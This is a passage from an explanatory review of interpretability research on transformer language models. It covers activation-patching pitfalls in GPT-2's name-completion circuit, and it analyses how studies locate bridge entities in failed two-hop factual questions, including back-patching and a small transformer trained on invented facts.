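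Their completeness test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checks whether both lose the same amount. They did when the heads were chosen at random or removed by whole class. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging selection, they found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The paper reports that the circuit failed this test, its hardest. A smaller circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers came even closer to the full model's ordinary score than the published circuit did, so the researchers could not have discovered those heads from that score.

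### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the Backup Name Movers by removing all three Name Movers at once. They expected serious damage, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They then used path patching on the damaged model to identify other heads that now influenced the output directly, and selected the eight with the strongest effect.

Even in the intact model, four of the eight backup heads behaved much like Name Movers. Two others attended equally to both names, one attended mostly to the first "John", and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads arose because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them, but they did not test this.

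The label "backup" suggests that each of these heads does more when the Name Movers are gone. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, checked this by removing each head first from the intact model and then from a model without its Name Movers. Removing one head in layer 10 lowered the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 in the damaged one, as the label suggests. Another head, in layer 11, harmed performance in the intact model but helped in the damaged one. But for three of the four heads that resemble Name Movers, removal had practically the same effect in both models, so these three apparently contribute to the answer independently of the main Name Movers, even in the intact model.

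Some of the compensation also comes from one of the Negative Name Movers. This head normally lowers the logit difference in favor of the right answer, and removing it from the intact model raises the difference by 1.25. Once the Name Movers are gone, the head raises the difference instead, and removing it lowers the difference by 0.27. Removing the Name Movers therefore also removes most of what this head counteracts, which makes the measured loss smaller.

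### Interaction effects in patching estimates

The two-component table assumes that components simply combine by "or" or "and". In a transformer, a patched component feeds into later layers together with everything that bypasses it, including the other heads in its layer and the residual stream. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that removal and restoration consequently measure different quantities:

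removal effect = restoration effect + interaction

The restoration effect is the component's contribution when all paths bypassing it keep their corrupted values. The interaction is how much that contribution changes when those bypassing paths have their clean values instead. Most studies rank components by removal, so their estimates include the interaction whether or not the researchers calculate it.

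Across 1,000 pairs of prompts, restoring head 9 in layer 9, a Name Mover, raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Removing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth among the heads. The interaction, the removal effect minus the restoration effect, is −2.281, almost as large in magnitude as the restoration effect.

The nine heads that detect the repeated name show the reverse pattern. All nine rank in the top 26 by removal, but only one does by restoration. Restoring a single one of them in a corrupted run has little effect, because the other heads still have values from a sentence without a repeated name. This resembles the case where the system requires both components. The researchers also removed these heads in pairs with S-Inhibition Heads. In all 36 combinations, the loss from removing both heads was smaller than the sum of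 the losses from removing each alone, which matches the table's entry for that case.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also derive what makes the interaction large:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the clean and the corrupted prompt, and δ_B is the corresponding change in what bypasses it. H̄ is the average curvature of the later computation, which measures how much the effect of one change depends on the other. If later layers only added up their inputs, H̄ would be zero and the two patching directions would give the same result.

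The choice of corrupted prompt therefore affects the result. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, the rankings of GPT-2 small's heads by removal and by restoration had a correlation of 0.51. When it only swapped the two names, the correlation rose to 0.92. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. But swapping can hide the heads that detect repetition. The sentence still contains a repeated name, so removing those heads has less effect, and all four Induction Heads drop out of the top 26 by removal.

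Tests on networks with known mechanisms can miss this problem. Tracr converts a written program into a transformer, which lets researchers check whether a method recovers the right components. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such transformers. A patching method may therefore do well on these networks and still give wrong results for components in a trained language model.

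Removing more heads can do less damage. When the researchers removed the circuit's 26 heads, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they removed all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference when the circuit is present and shift it towards the wrong name when the circuit is absent, so their contribution can't be described by a single number.

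### A patched direction can use a normally dormant path

Researchers often patch a single direction in the activation vector, rather than a whole head or layer, to locate information more precisely. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can have the expected effect through a path that the unmodified network does not use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number. Given an input x, it computes three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and then the output 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. The first value follows the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so it is dormant. The third both follows the input and determines the output.

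Patching along a direction v, a vector of length 1, changes the hidden values from h to

h + ((h′ − h)·v) v

where h′ comes from the other input. Suppose the network is processing 1 and the experimenter patches from a run on 5. Patching h₁ alone changes nothing in the output, and neither does patching h₂ alone, since it is zero in both runs. But if v points equally along h₁ and h₂, the patch turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The difference between the inputs, which the network can see only in the disconnected value h₁, has spilled into the dormant value h₂. The patch works perfectly, although neither value contributes to the answer in an ordinary run.

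Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name task. They used optimisation to search the MLP in layer 8 for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. The 2022 study had found no significant contribution from that layer. They compared this direction with one they found in the residual stream after the same layer, where the S-Inhibition Heads pass their signal to the Name Movers. They repeated each patch after removing the part of the direction that, by their definition, has no connection to the later computation.

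| What the researchers patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

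Patching the MLP direction cut the preference for the right name by almost half, but patching the entire layer slightly strengthened that preference. Removing the disconnected part also eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such a direction evidently can exist even if the layer has learned nothing about the task.

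Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that flipping at most 4.2 per cent of answers with a patch hardly counts as finding a representation. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the answer in this circuit, so one that reliably shifts the score by half is significant even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

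Wu and colleagues also apply the test for a disconnected part to the copying network. Even h₃, the value that carries the signal, appears to fail the test there, because the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5 after they remove the disconnected part. But they get 1.8 only because they don't rescale the shortened vector. When it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the patch gives 5 again, but so does a patch along the misleading direction after the same treatment. The test therefore does not distinguish the two directions in this small network, and the whole-layer patch and the random weights are better evidence against the MLP direction in GPT-2.

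Makelov and colleagues concede that patching the whole layer cannot settle the question either. The MLP could contain two directions that both carry the information and cancel each other out. Patching only one of them would then expose a real effect. They consider this unlikely, because nearly every MLP between two communicating heads would have to contain such a pair.

The same problem arises with stored facts. Makelov and colleagues found directions that made a model say the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, and patching the whole MLP activation had very little effect. Similarly, if an experimenter inserts a "John Lennon" direction into a failed two-hop run and the model then answers "Yoko Ono", the patch may have supplied the missing bridge entity, or it may have opened a route to the answer that the model does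 not normally use.

### Whether papers state what they assume

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers should state the assumptions needed for an intervention to identify a mechanism. They list three for activation patching: the components found account for all the relevant pathways, the patch does not activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the chosen score captures the behaviour being studied.

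Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers on model internals and found none with a section devoted to such assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five of the papers used a measure such as faithfulness in place of an argument that the proposed mechanism was the cause, and another three did this to some extent. A second audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 substituted a measure for an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between their two coders.

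The larger audit is weak evidence. Its coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, and an abstract could hardly contain a section on assumptions. They also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions. The ten papers in the first audit were deliberately chosen, and one person coded them.

The audit is also somewhat unfair to the name-completion study. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads and did not state that their circuit includes every pathway. The circuit has 26 heads, and in the 2022 paper Wang and colleagues tested it for completeness and reported that it failed. They did not state how their causal claims depend on that result. The risk of opening a dormant path, by contrast, became a prominent concern only after Makelov and colleagues described it a year later.

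### Tests that narrow the alternatives

None of this makes patching uninformative. A combination of tests can rule out explanations that any one of them leaves open.

Patching in both directions distinguishes the two-component cases. If a component matters when restored but hardly when removed, it probably has a substitute. If it matters when removed but hardly when restored, it probably depends on others. Removing components together then shows which ones are involved, as it did for the backup heads. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components, so Wang and colleagues could not test every subset of 26 heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues suggest using interaction scores to decide which groups to examine.

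Path-specific tests can reveal a component's contribution even when other components would compensate for its removal. Removing head 9 in layer 9 entirely has little effect because later heads compensate. In the 2022 study, the same head had a large effect when the researchers patched only its direct route to the output, because this leaves the other attention heads unchanged. Such tests can also connect a direction to the components that write and read it. Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction in the residual stream would most strongly shift the Name Movers' attention between the two names. It closely resembled the direction their search had found (a similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for unrelated directions). They also confirmed that the S-Inhibition Heads write to the direction from their search. The MLP direction had no comparable support.

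Testing on held-out prompts, which play no part in choosing the intervention, guards against overfitting. Makelov and colleagues found that when their search used only a few names, it could produce a direction that worked for those names but not in general. They therefore tested every direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. The misleading MLP direction passed this test, so success on held-out prompts shows that an effect generalises, but not that the model normally uses the direction that produces it.

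New prompts are more informative when the proposed mechanism predicts that the model will fail on them. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the visit to the store and John's gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23.4 per cent of these prompts, compared with 0.7 per cent of ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors.

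This behavioural result supports the claim that the model relies on repetition. It is weaker evidence about the particular heads, since any mechanism that discards repeated names would make the same mistake. The S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary" in these prompts, which the original analysis had not covered. Joshi and colleagues similarly write that removing a circuit establishes an effect on the prompts tested, "not yet a unique localisation". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, applies the same limit to necessity and sufficiency, which hold only for the interventions and contexts that researchers have tried.

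## Failed questions in which the intermediate answer is already present

A model may know who performed "Imagine" and who John Lennon's spouse is, yet fail to name the spouse of the performer. A natural guess is that it never identified Lennon. Two studies from 2024 looked inside language models for intermediate answers like Lennon, called bridge entities. Yang and colleagues measured them across all their prompts, whether or not the model answered correctly. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues compared the questions that models failed with the ones they got right. They studied six Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia models, all released in 2023 or 2024. Newer models answer many more of these two-hop questions correctly, so the percentages describe an earlier generation, but researchers still use and dispute the methods.

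### Measuring recall and use of the bridge entity

The score that Yang and colleagues obtained with the logit lens, for how strongly Llama 2 recalls Stevie Wonder at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", is a log probability:

recall(ℓ) = log softmax(LayerNorm(x(ℓ)) · W)[first token of "Stevie Wonder"]

Here x(ℓ) is the activation in layer ℓ, W is the unembedding matrix, LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before W, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Besides changing the song, the researchers changed the relation, for instance to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The original phrase gave the higher recall score in up to 63 per cent of cases in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 76 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter one. This was somewhat less often than when they changed the song.

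For the second hop, they compared the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt, p₂, with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", p₁:

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂), where H(q, p) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

H is the cross-entropy, which is large when q gives little probability to words that p favours. A higher consistency score therefore means the two sets of predictions are more alike. The score does not depend on the right answer, so it can reflect use of the bridge entity even if the model is wrong about Wonder's mother.

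The researchers then calculated the slope of this score along g, the direction in which a small change to the activation raises recall fastest:

d/dα consistency(x + αg), at α = 0

A positive slope counted as evidence for the second hop. In a model with random weights, the slope was positive about half the time, which confirms that the chance level is 50 per cent. But the test records only the sign of the slope, so an effect far too small to change any answer counts as much as a large one.

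For the smallest model, both tests succeeded together in at most 46 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent by chance. This adds little to the separate results of 71 and 64 per cent, since two unrelated tests with those success rates would both succeed about 45 per cent of the time (0.71 × 0.64). Results also varied widely between types of question. In the largest model, both tests succeeded in more than 64 per cent of cases for 12 of the 52 types, while other types showed almost no evidence of two-hop reasoning.

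### How Biran and colleagues selected successes and failures

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each model, they then filtered out questions it could answer by a shortcut, using two shortened versions of prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first version left out the song, giving "The spouse of the performer is". If the model still answered "Yoko Ono", it may have been naming a popular person, so they dropped the question. The second left out the relation, giving "The spouse of Imagine is", to catch a direct association between the song and the answer. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, 71,569 questions remained.

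These filters detect only shortcuts that still work when part of the question is missing. A model that had memorised the answer to the complete question could pass both filters. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) traces shortcuts to the training data, where the song and the answer, or the relation and the answer, may often appear together.

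The researchers defined success and failure by different checks:

| Check | Successful questions | Failed questions |
|---|---|---|
| First hop, asked alone | right | right |
| Second hop, asked alone | not required | right |
| Two-hop question | right | wrong |

The failed questions make up the composition gap. The successful ones may include cases in which the model cannot give the intermediate answer, such as the name of Lennon's spouse, when asked directly but still answers the two-hop question, which would suggest a shortcut. The researchers sampled up to 100 successful and 50 failed questions for each type of bridge entity, which gave 379 successful and 371 failed questions for Llama 3 8B. They did not match the two groups by relation or by how well known the entities were, so an uneven mix of questions could produce a difference between the groups or hide one.

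### Where Patchscopes found the bridge entity

In the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the researchers examined the last token of the song title and the last token of the whole prompt. Their Patchscopes prompt described Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung before the placeholder, and they counted John Lennon as decoded if the model continued with a description of him.

The table gives the share of questions in which Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the title and the share in which it found the final answer at the end of the prompt. The number in brackets is the average layer at which the entity first appeared.

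| Model | Bridge entity, successes | Bridge entity, failures | Final answer, successes | Final answer, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% (8.9) | 41% (9.1) | 73% (16.2) | 47% (17.5) |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% (7.7) | 48% (7.4) | 71% (16.9) | 33% (16.9) |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% (8.9) | 46% (11.9) | 74% (13.5) | 40% (17.2) |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% (27.1) | 57% (29.2) | 86% (30.7) | 50% (35.9) |
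| Pythia 6.9B | 75% (5.4) | 78% (4.9) | 80% (14.1) | 65% (13.6) |
| Pythia 12B | 73% (5.0) | 61% (6.3) | 77% (13.5) | 52% (17.2) |

In Llama 3 8B, Patchscopes found the bridge entity as often in failures as in successes. It found one in about 170 of the 371 failed questions, but would have found none, apart from accidental matches, if every failure came from a missing bridge entity. It found the final answer much more often in successes (74 per cent) than in failures (40 per cent), so many of these failures seem to arise after the first hop. The results for Llama 2 7B and Pythia 12B are less clear. Patchscopes found the bridge entity less often in their failures than in their successes, by 15 and 12 percentage points respectively, so a missing or weaker bridge entity may explain some of their errors.

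The model may represent Lennon even when Patchscopes does not find him. The successful questions provide a check on this, because a model that outputs "Yoko Ono" must represent at least the beginning of her name at the last position by the final layer. Patchscopes nevertheless found the final answer in only 71 to 86 per cent of successes, a shortfall that Biran and colleagues attribute to the approximations in decoding. It could miss Lennon for the same reason. The model might also represent him at another position, or it might have answered without using him as an intermediate answer.

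False matches are also possible. The researchers inserted the activation from every layer into every layer of the second prompt and sampled three continuations each time. With 32 layers, that makes about 3,000 continuations per question and position, and a single match was enough to count. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Layer-Order Inversion* that activations from early layers can produce random text that happens to mention a common entity, such as a country. When they discarded the 90 per cent of outputs least similar to the questions, the first bridge entity in Llama 3 8B appeared on average at layer 6.3 instead of 4.6.

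Accidental matches might be equally common in successes and failures, which alone could produce similar rates. Biran and colleagues do not report how often the same search finds a wrong performer, a figure that would show how serious this problem is. The large difference for the final answer suggests that Patchscopes detects more than noise, at least at the last position.

### Does the bridge entity form too late?

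Biran and colleagues propose that the model identifies Lennon in its early layers, passes this information to the end of the prompt, and looks up his spouse in later layers. If it identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer first appeared three layers later in failures than in successes, as this explanation predicts. But the delay was only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the intermediate answer appeared slightly earlier in failures.

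The layer at which the bridge entity is detected also depends on the tool. With the logit lens, Yang and colleagues found the strongest evidence for the first hop in layer 31, near the end of Llama 2 7B, whereas with Patchscopes the bridge entity first appeared around layer 9. Biran and colleagues explain that an early activation can encode Lennon in a form that the logit lens does not rank highly. They could decode Lennon from late-layer activations almost only when they inserted those activations after the final layer, which is roughly what the logit lens does.

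To find out when information moves from the title to the end of the prompt, the researchers blocked attention between the two positions, seven layers at a time, and combined the result with two decoding tests. In Llama 3 8B, they first detected a transfer at layer 10.2 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 7.5 when it failed. They used a stricter criterion for successes, where blocking had to make the answer wrong, than for failures, where any change in the generated text counted. A looser criterion is likely to be met at an earlier layer, so the gap may not mean that the model passes information on too early in failures, before a representation of Lennon has formed.

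### Back-patching

If the later layers lack the facts for the second hop, giving their activations to earlier layers might repair the answer. Biran and colleagues call this back-patching. For the "Imagine" question, it works as follows:

1. Run the prompt normally and save the activation at one position in a later layer, for example layer 15.
2. Run the same prompt again and replace the activation at the same position in an earlier layer, for example layer 5, with the saved one.
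3. Let the model continue from layer 5 and generate an answer, always choosing the most probable token.

The saved activation passes through layers 6 to 15 a second time, so the model can apply early-layer knowledge to a result it first reached in a later layer. The experimenter does not need to know the bridge entity, and the run uses nothing from another question.

The researchers tried this at the title and at the end of the prompt. They counted a failed question as repaired if at least one pair of layers led to the right answer.

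| Model | Failures repaired at the title | Failures repaired at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

The paper's headline figure of 66 per cent comes from one position in Pythia 6.9B, where 134 of 202 failed questions had at least one successful pair of layers. It does not measure the accuracy of a single pair chosen in advance and used for every question.

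A search this large can succeed by accident. A model with 32 layers has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs in which the saved activation comes from a later layer than the one it replaces. Suppose that each patch had a 0.2 per cent chance of producing the right answer for reasons unrelated to the second hop, and that all attempts were independent. The probability of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.002)⁴⁹⁶ ≈ 0.63

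or 63 per cent. The 0.2 per cent is an invented number, and the attempts are not really independent, because patches between neighbouring layers are similar. The same assumptions would predict a success rate of 99.8 per cent for Llama 3 70B, whose 80 layers give 3,160 pairs, but the observed rates were 57 and 58 per cent. The calculation therefore does not describe these models. It shows only that a very small accidental success rate can become a large one when the experimenter searches hundreds of pairs for every question.

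Accidental repairs are most plausible when the right answer already scores just below another candidate. Such cases are likely, since Patchscopes decoded the right answer in 33 to 65 per cent of failures.

In the one comparison Biran and colleagues report, back-patching kept accuracy at 100 per cent on questions the model already answered correctly. But they applied the same rule, counting a question as a pass if any pair preserved its answer. Some of the hundreds of pairs will hardly change the computation, so this result does not show how often a given pair spoils a correct answer. They report no test with activations from other questions or with random changes of the same size, and they did not choose a pair on some questions and test it on others. They acknowledge that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, because only some pairs work and nobody knows in advance which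 ones.

In Llama 2 13B, repairs at the title came mostly from activations in the lower layers, where the first hop is resolved. Repairs at the end of the prompt came mostly from upper-layer activations and worked best when the activation was inserted into a low layer. This fits the proposed explanation, but a change in a low layer also has more opportunity to affect the output, so random disturbances might produce part of this pattern.

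Back-patching still shows that an altered run can correctly answer many failed questions. No other prompt supplied the answer, so this is evidence that the model's own weights and its activations on the same prompt can be sufficient. It does not establish that the original run failed because it resolved the intermediate answer too late. Upper-layer activations at the end of the prompt may already represent Yoko Ono, in which case the patch could strengthen that answer instead of enabling a new lookup of Lennon's spouse.

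### Other explanations for the same failures

Later work on the same dataset supports the idea that the bridge entity is often present in failures, and that it can even outscore the right answer. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) tested Llama 2 7B on 568 prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", in which every entity was a person. Of the three candidates they compared, the right answer (here Leopold) scored highest in 52.3 per cent of cases, the bridge entity (Mozart's mother, Maria) in 42.4 per cent and the answer that skips the bridge (Mozart's own spouse) in 5.3 per cent.

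When the bridge entity outscored the correct answer, the model drew more heavily on information in the upper layers at the word "mother". That information reached the end of the prompt around layer 28 and activated some knowledge about Maria's spouse in the last layers, but it raised the score of Maria, the bridge entity, even more. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou say this partially agrees with the "too late" explanation. The second hop does begin in these cases, but its result scores lower than the bridge entity.

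Liu and colleagues question whether the two hops happen in sequence. They applied Patchscopes to questions with two to four hops from MQuAKE, a benchmark that lists the intermediate facts for each question. Llama 3 8B answered all the questions in this comparison correctly. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared at the subject before the final answer appeared at the end of the prompt, on average, as in the earlier study. But among 258 individual questions in which both were decodable, the final answer appeared first in 37.2 per cent. With four hops, the final answer appeared before the first bridge entity in 69.8 per cent of 116 questions.

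Liu and colleagues suggest that models recall many related facts at once, including possible final answers, and select among them in later layers. On this account, a model fails when it recalls the later facts too weakly in the context of the longer question, or does not select them. Back-patching would then work by strengthening the model's early recall of the answer. Liu and colleagues reinterpret the 2024 result this way, but they did not run a back-patching experiment that could distinguish the two accounts. Their evidence about order also relies on Patchscopes, which they warn can produce false matches, so an early trace of "Yoko Ono" would not prove that the model skipped Lennon.

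A sequential route does seem to exist for some questions. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on prompts that name a city and ask for the capital of its country, which the model answered correctly 98 per cent of the time. From layer 12 on, a simple probe could read the country with at least 92 per cent accuracy both at the city's name and at the end of the prompt. The experimenters also replaced the part of the activation that represents the country in layers between 8 and 16. This changed the answer in 79 per cent of 1,038 pairs when done at the city's name, but never when done at the end of the prompt. The probe could therefore read the country at a position where the model did not use it, and the same may be true of the bridge entities that Patchscopes found in failed questions.

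### Patches chosen in advance

Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, point out that back-patching repairs failures only when the experimenter chooses the best pair of layers for each question. They avoided this search by studying Ouro, a family of models that run the text through the same stack of layers four times. Because the weights are the same on every pass, the natural place to insert an activation from the third pass is the same layer of the first. They transferred only the attention queries at the end of the prompt, the vectors used to select which earlier text a position draws on. They fixed this procedure before running the first such experiment.

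The questions were of the type "What color is in Bob's box?", with all the facts in the prompt and four colours to choose from. The test used questions that the model answered incorrectly after the first pass but correctly after the third. Inserting the later queries into the first pass corrected 89.8 per cent of these answers in the smaller model and 96.9 per cent in the larger one. Inserting queries from another question corrected only 23.7 and 20.6 per cent, about what guessing among four colours would give, so the correction depended on the content of the inserted queries.

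The researchers also inserted queries from a prompt in which Bob had a different box. The two models then named the colour that their own prompt gave for that box in 45 and 48 per cent of cases, and the other prompt's answer in 13 and 8 per cent. This suggests that the queries carried information about the bridge entity more often than they carried the finished answer, although about a third of the larger model's responses followed the position of a line in the text instead.

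The effect was much weaker for questions about real facts, with the relevant passages supplied. The larger model's own later queries repaired 33.6 per cent of the selected failures, compared with 19.4 per cent for another question's queries. The smaller model showed almost no difference, at 7.4 and 6.3 per cent. When the researchers patched only the last quarter of the larger model's layers, the repair rate rose to 62.7 per cent, but another question's queries also repaired 32.8 per cent, with a single patch and no search over layers. *Hopping Too Late* reports no comparable figure to subtract from its 66 per cent.

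In two ordinary transformers, the model's own queries for a question did better than queries from another question by only 1.7 percentage points in one and at most 8.9 in the other. This result doesn't support the idea that later activations generally repair earlier ones. It isn't a failed replication of back-patching, however, because Mu and Wang moved only the queries, over at most 16 layers, and the facts were in the prompt.

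Other studies that reused back-patching give it more support. *Auto-Patching* (2025) kept the source and target layers five apart and found the highest accuracy on two-hop questions when the activation came from layers 10 to 12. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to models that process both images and text, where the representations of an image come to resemble those of an equivalent text only in later layers. Moving the image representations back to earlier layers closed, on average, a third of the accuracy gap between image and text versions of tasks such as counting objects. This is good evidence that information can reach a useful form too late, though in a different kind of task.

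*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) argues that the bridge entity in two-hop questions appears late because of fine-tuning, a further round of training on a finished model. Fine-tuning cannot fully explain the failures that Biran and colleagues studied, because their questions concerned real-world facts that the models had learned in pretraining.

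## A small transformer that forms the intermediate answer but cannot use it

Biran and colleagues could not check which facts had appeared together in their models' pretraining data, so the questions a model failed may have differed in training history from those it answered correctly. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zili Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this uncertainty by training a small transformer from scratch on invented facts, so they knew every sequence in its training data. They found a type of two-hop question that the model nearly always failed and traced the failure to its upper layers.

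### Exposed and isolated facts

The researchers created 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each a single token with no meaning outside the experiment. Every entity has 20 relations that lead to randomly chosen entities, which makes 40,000 facts. Each fact is three tokens, such as "e17 r4 e302", and the model must predict the last token from the first two. A two-hop question adds a second relation. Given "e17 r4 r9", the model must identify e302 as the bridge entity, follow r9 from there and output the entity it reaches.

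The model had 8 layers and followed the design of GPT-2. It trained on all 40,000 facts individually, but the researchers built two-hop training questions from only 38,000 of them (95 per cent), the exposed facts. They made 273,600 questions, so an exposed fact served as the first hop in about seven questions and as the second hop in about seven others. The model saw the other 2,000 facts, the isolated ones, only on their own.

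Each hop of a test question can use an exposed or an isolated fact, which gives four test sets. In their names, I stands for in-distribution (exposed) and O for out-of-distribution (isolated).

| Test set | First-hop fact | Second-hop fact | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-II | exposed | exposed | 100% |
| Test-OI | isolated | exposed | over 80% |
| Test-IO | exposed | isolated | almost 0% |
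| Test-OO | isolated | isolated | almost 0% |

The Test-II questions are new combinations of facts that each appeared in other combinations during training. At first the model only memorized its training questions. After much more training it could also answer the Test-II questions, and later most of the Test-OI questions. Accuracy on Test-IO and Test-OO stayed near zero through 3.5 million training steps, although the model had learned every individual fact. The composition gap on those two sets is therefore close to 100 per cent.

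The failure depends on the second fact rather than the bridge entity. On average, 19 of an entity's 20 facts were exposed, so the model had almost always used the same entity as a bridge in training, but with other relations.

### Identical activations up to the last token

The sequence "e17 r4" is the complete prompt for a single fact and also the beginning of every two-hop question that starts with that fact. Because attention reaches only backwards, the activations at these two tokens cannot depend on what follows, so they are identical in all these runs. This experiment therefore avoids the usual problem that single-hop and two-hop prompts produce different activations.

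Suppose the fact about e302 and r9 is isolated, while the one about e302 and r12 is exposed. The model fails "e17 r4 r9" and succeeds on "e17 r4 r12", with the same activations at "e17" and "r4". Since those activations lead to the right answer in the second question, they must contain the bridge entity early enough and in a usable form. The failure therefore arises at the last token, where the model must combine the bridge entity with the second relation. This argument relies only on the model's design and its answers, but it works only because the experimenters gave both prompts the same first two tokens. It doesn't show why the last step fails.

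### Locating and swapping the bridge entity

The researchers first examined the model's internal states with the logit lens, which reads them without changing them. At the first relation, the bridge entity becomes more probable from layer to layer and has a high probability by layer 5. At the second relation, the final answer starts to gain probability after layer 5. The researchers therefore treated the output of layer 5 at the first relation as the model's representation of the bridge entity. Early in training, the final answer was already probable while the bridge entity had not clearly formed, as one would expect from a model that has memorised its training questions. These results support a two-step process in the finished model.

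In their next test, for a question with e302 as its bridge entity, they replaced the layer-5 activation at the first relation with one from a different fact that also ends in e302. They also took the second relation from a question with another answer, so the model could not rely on an answer already encoded there. If the model still answers correctly, it must represent e302 in much the same way whichever fact led to it.

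Early in training, such swaps usually failed. Swaps that used activations from exposed facts began to succeed at about the time Test-II accuracy rose, and those from isolated facts began to succeed later, as Test-OI accuracy rose. This is good evidence for why an isolated fact can serve as the first hop: the model eventually represents its result in the same form as that of an exposed fact. However, the researchers made all these swaps in two-hop training questions, whose second facts were exposed, so the results don't show why the model fails when the second fact is isolated.

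As a control, the researchers replaced the same activation with random noise, and accuracy dropped. The drop shows that the model did not ignore this activation. If it had, it would have passed every swap anyway. Inserting a different entity and checking whether the answer changed to match it would have been a more specific test.

### What the upper layers do with a single fact

Since the model can form the bridge entity, Zili Zhang and colleagues looked for the fault in how layers 6 to 8 carry out the second hop. They propose that training on single facts teaches these layers to output an entity the lower layers have already found, but not to look up a fact about an entity.

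To test this, they checked how well one fixed matrix W could predict the final activation from the activation in an earlier layer ℓ:

h(final) ≈ W · h(ℓ)

For single facts, the prediction from layer 5 was almost perfect on examples not used to fit W. It was clearly worse at the second relation of two-hop questions. This fits the proposal that by layer 5 the model has found the answer to a single-fact question and only has to convert it into an output, while in a two-hop question it still has to look up the answer. But this test also only reads activations. Any model that performs its second hop in the upper layers should show the same contrast, whether or not it fails on isolated facts.

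Attention blocking gives stronger evidence because it intervenes in the model's computation. The researchers stopped the last token from attending to the token before it, three layers at a time. On single-fact questions, blocking the lower layers greatly reduced accuracy, while blocking layers 6 to 8 had only a minor effect. On two-hop questions, blocking the lower layers barely affected accuracy, while blocking layers 6 to 8 reduced it to nearly zero.

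The model therefore looks up single facts in its lower layers and carries out the second hop in its upper layers. Training on an isolated fact does not push the upper layers to learn it, because the lower layers already supply the answer. This makes the proposed cause plausible. But blocking can lower accuracy only on questions that the model would otherwise get right, so this test also provides evidence only about successful runs.

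### Teaching the upper layers the missing facts

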